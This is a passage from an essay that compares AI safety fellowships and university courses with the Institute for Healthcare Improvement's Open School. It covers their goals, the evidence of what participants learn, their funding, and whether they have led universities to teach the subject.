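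Those hours probably help participants learn. Stanford's students valued their project mentors more than IHI's online courses, and coaching seems to have helped the Virginia residents most. In a discussion of outer alignment, participants can object that a supposed failure was only a bug, and a good facilitator can ask what would count as evidence either way, which a multiple-choice quiz doesn't allow. But BlueDot has not published a test of what its participants learn, so the advantage is a reasonable guess based on evidence from other fields.

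The programmes also have different goals. IHI wanted every future nurse, pharmacist and doctor to know how errors happen, so a nurse who learned to run a PDSA cycle and stayed on the same ward for 30 years would be a success. BlueDot promotes its course as "a launchpad for your AI safety career", and MATS reports how many of its alumni work in the field. A fellow who went back to building recommendation software, and built it more carefully, would not count as a success by that measure.

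The fellowships mostly miss the people whom a compulsory course would reach. Many machine learning students will never apply to BlueDot but will go on to build systems that other people rely on. A lecturer could assign them the readings from a fellowship, but the discussions would need staff, and departments already complain that they have too few.

### Have fellowships led to university teaching?

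Universities have begun to teach AI safety for credit. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, reviewed a sample of courses, including Stanford's introduction to AI safety, a seminar at Princeton and a class on trustworthy AI at Carnegie Mellon. They chose the examples to illustrate the range, so the list doesn't show how common such courses are. Students in the Stanford course do assignments on adversarial testing, which means trying to make a system fail. Those at Princeton read and present technical papers.

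The clearest sign of student influence is at the University of California, Berkeley, where students lead the introductory course, with readings and two or three small projects. Tan and colleagues list it among university courses and describe BlueDot as outside degree programmes. They do not say whether the student teachers had taken part in a fellowship, so the course shows that students can create university teaching but not that a fellowship prompted them to.

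Boaz Barak, a professor, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025 with a team of teaching assistants. The head assistant published the course materials and an account of its organisation, *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, as a guide for other universities, and considers the course "a good thing which more universities should do". This direct attempt to get other universities to start teaching the subject came from a department rather than a fellowship.

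Barak's own contacts seem to have affected which speakers he could get. A reader's comment on *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) quotes him as saying that it was easier for him to get speakers from OpenAI. This surprised the reader, because other AI safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field.

Harvard's student group may have helped create an audience for the course, but neither Barak nor the assistant is known to have credited it in their posts. The group ran its own fellowship that same autumn and recruited again for spring 2026, so the credit course did not immediately replace the fellowship. It is even harder to tell whether the group led to the course than whether the University of Chicago chapter led to the quality track there.

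Student groups can also reach lecturers directly. In *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide to running such groups, an organiser recalls a physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research, found that AI safety was a much bigger subject than she had expected, and became a regular attendee. The organiser does not say whether the professor taught any AI safety.

#### Lecturers who borrow from fellowships

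Tan and colleagues come closest to showing that a lecturer borrowed from a fellowship. Before designing a course for a science and engineering university in Japan, they looked at how BlueDot and several universities taught AI safety. They found that Japanese courses tended to focus on ethics and general knowledge and to give students less practice in testing systems for failures.

Their own course ran for seven weeks in 2024, with one three-and-a-half-hour session a week. It was a graduate elective, open to exchange students at both levels, and 35 students enrolled. The students did no programming. They learned the basics of machine learning, then outer and inner alignment, which MIT's reading group also teaches, and heard talks by outside speakers from industry and non-profits. Each of the seven student groups finished by choosing a risk, proposing a way to test for it and arguing for a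 remedy.

Of the 19 students who answered a survey at the end, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. These are students' own ratings, from just over half the class, with no test beforehand. One project later became a peer-reviewed paper at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. This is stronger evidence of learning, but only for one group.

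BlueDot was one of several influences on this course, and the shared topics could equally have come from the research literature that everybody in the field reads. The course still resembles the best uses of the Open School, because a lecturer took outside ideas, added discussion and an assessed project, and gave students credit.

#### Universities that leave it to the fellowships

No university department appears to have publicly told its students to take a fellowship instead of a departmental course. Fellowships may still replace courses in less visible ways. A computing department with an active student group might feel the relief that Vineet Arora described at the University of Chicago, but nobody has asked departments whether they do.

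Recruiters already treat the two routes as equivalent. ML4Good (2026), which runs short residential courses for about 20 people at a time, asks applicants to have taken a first step into the subject, such as completing a BlueDot or university course or attending events at a local student group. This is sensible for a recruiter, but it gives students less reason to press their department for a course.

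Schools could use the Open School in place of their own teaching mainly by assigning its modules. Assigned modules hardly exist in AI safety. A lecturer can't require a class of 200 to win places at MATS, and could assign BlueDot's course only if BlueDot accepted every student who applied.

### Is the Open School a precedent?

Medical schools in 2008 had too few lecturers who could teach patient safety, and computing departments now report too few who can teach any kind of AI. In both fields an outside organisation offered free teaching to volunteers, student groups formed around it, and the organisers measured success mainly by the number of participants. If the similarity holds, AI safety fellowships could reach hundreds of thousands of people and still leave required courses almost unchanged, as the Open School probably did.

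IHI's courses did not end the shortage of trained lecturers in medicine, and AI safety fellowships might worsen the shortage in computing. MATS recruits people who are good at research and places many of them in companies and non-profits, some of which can pay far more than a university. A few may return to teach, but MATS does not publish how many do.

The main objection is that AI safety may not be a subject that everyone needs. Every doctor and nurse can harm a patient, so patient safety belongs in every clinical degree. But if AI safety is a research speciality, like the study of a particular disease, then a selective programme such as MATS, which trains 120 researchers at a time, is the right design. The Open School would then not be a precedent for MATS, which would be better compared with a doctorate. MATS itself likens its application process to applying to doctoral supervisors.

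Tan and colleagues take the opposite view and call AI safety education a "core competency", because students now use generative AI long before they hear of its risks. They define it modestly, as the ability to recognise common failures, plan simple tests and propose remedies. That is close to what QI 102 and PS 102 teach about hospitals, and anybody who builds AI systems for a living should probably learn it. Most software engineers do not need to learn inner alignment research. The Open School is therefore a useful guide for introductory teaching such as BlueDot's, but a poor one for MATS.

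Universities could also find it easier to add safety to computing than to medicine, because medical schools had full timetables and AI degrees are still new. Muzny and colleagues found that the number of AI majors rose from 62 to 73 between the end of January and April 2026. A department designing a new degree can include a safety course without removing existing lectures, and more than a third of the majors already include an ethics course. Approval of a new degree takes one to two years, so the choices departments make now will last for some time.

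Computing departments have no equivalent of the ACGME requiring them to teach safety. A machine learning lecturer who wants to persuade a dean to add the subject can point only to a curriculum guideline that nobody enforces. In medicine, the ACGME's rule seems to have mattered more than the supply of free courses.

AI safety fellowships most resemble the free Open School in their funding, because both last only as long as somebody is willing to pay for them. Fellowships depend on fewer funders than IHI did, since two linked donors supplied 96% of MATS's cash gifts in 2025. Their costs also rise with every participant, so they would shrink quickly if a donor stopped giving. Open Philanthropy found a successor, Kairos, before it stopped paying student organisers directly. If that funding ended, a university whose only AI safety teaching was a student reading group would have no course to fall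 back on.
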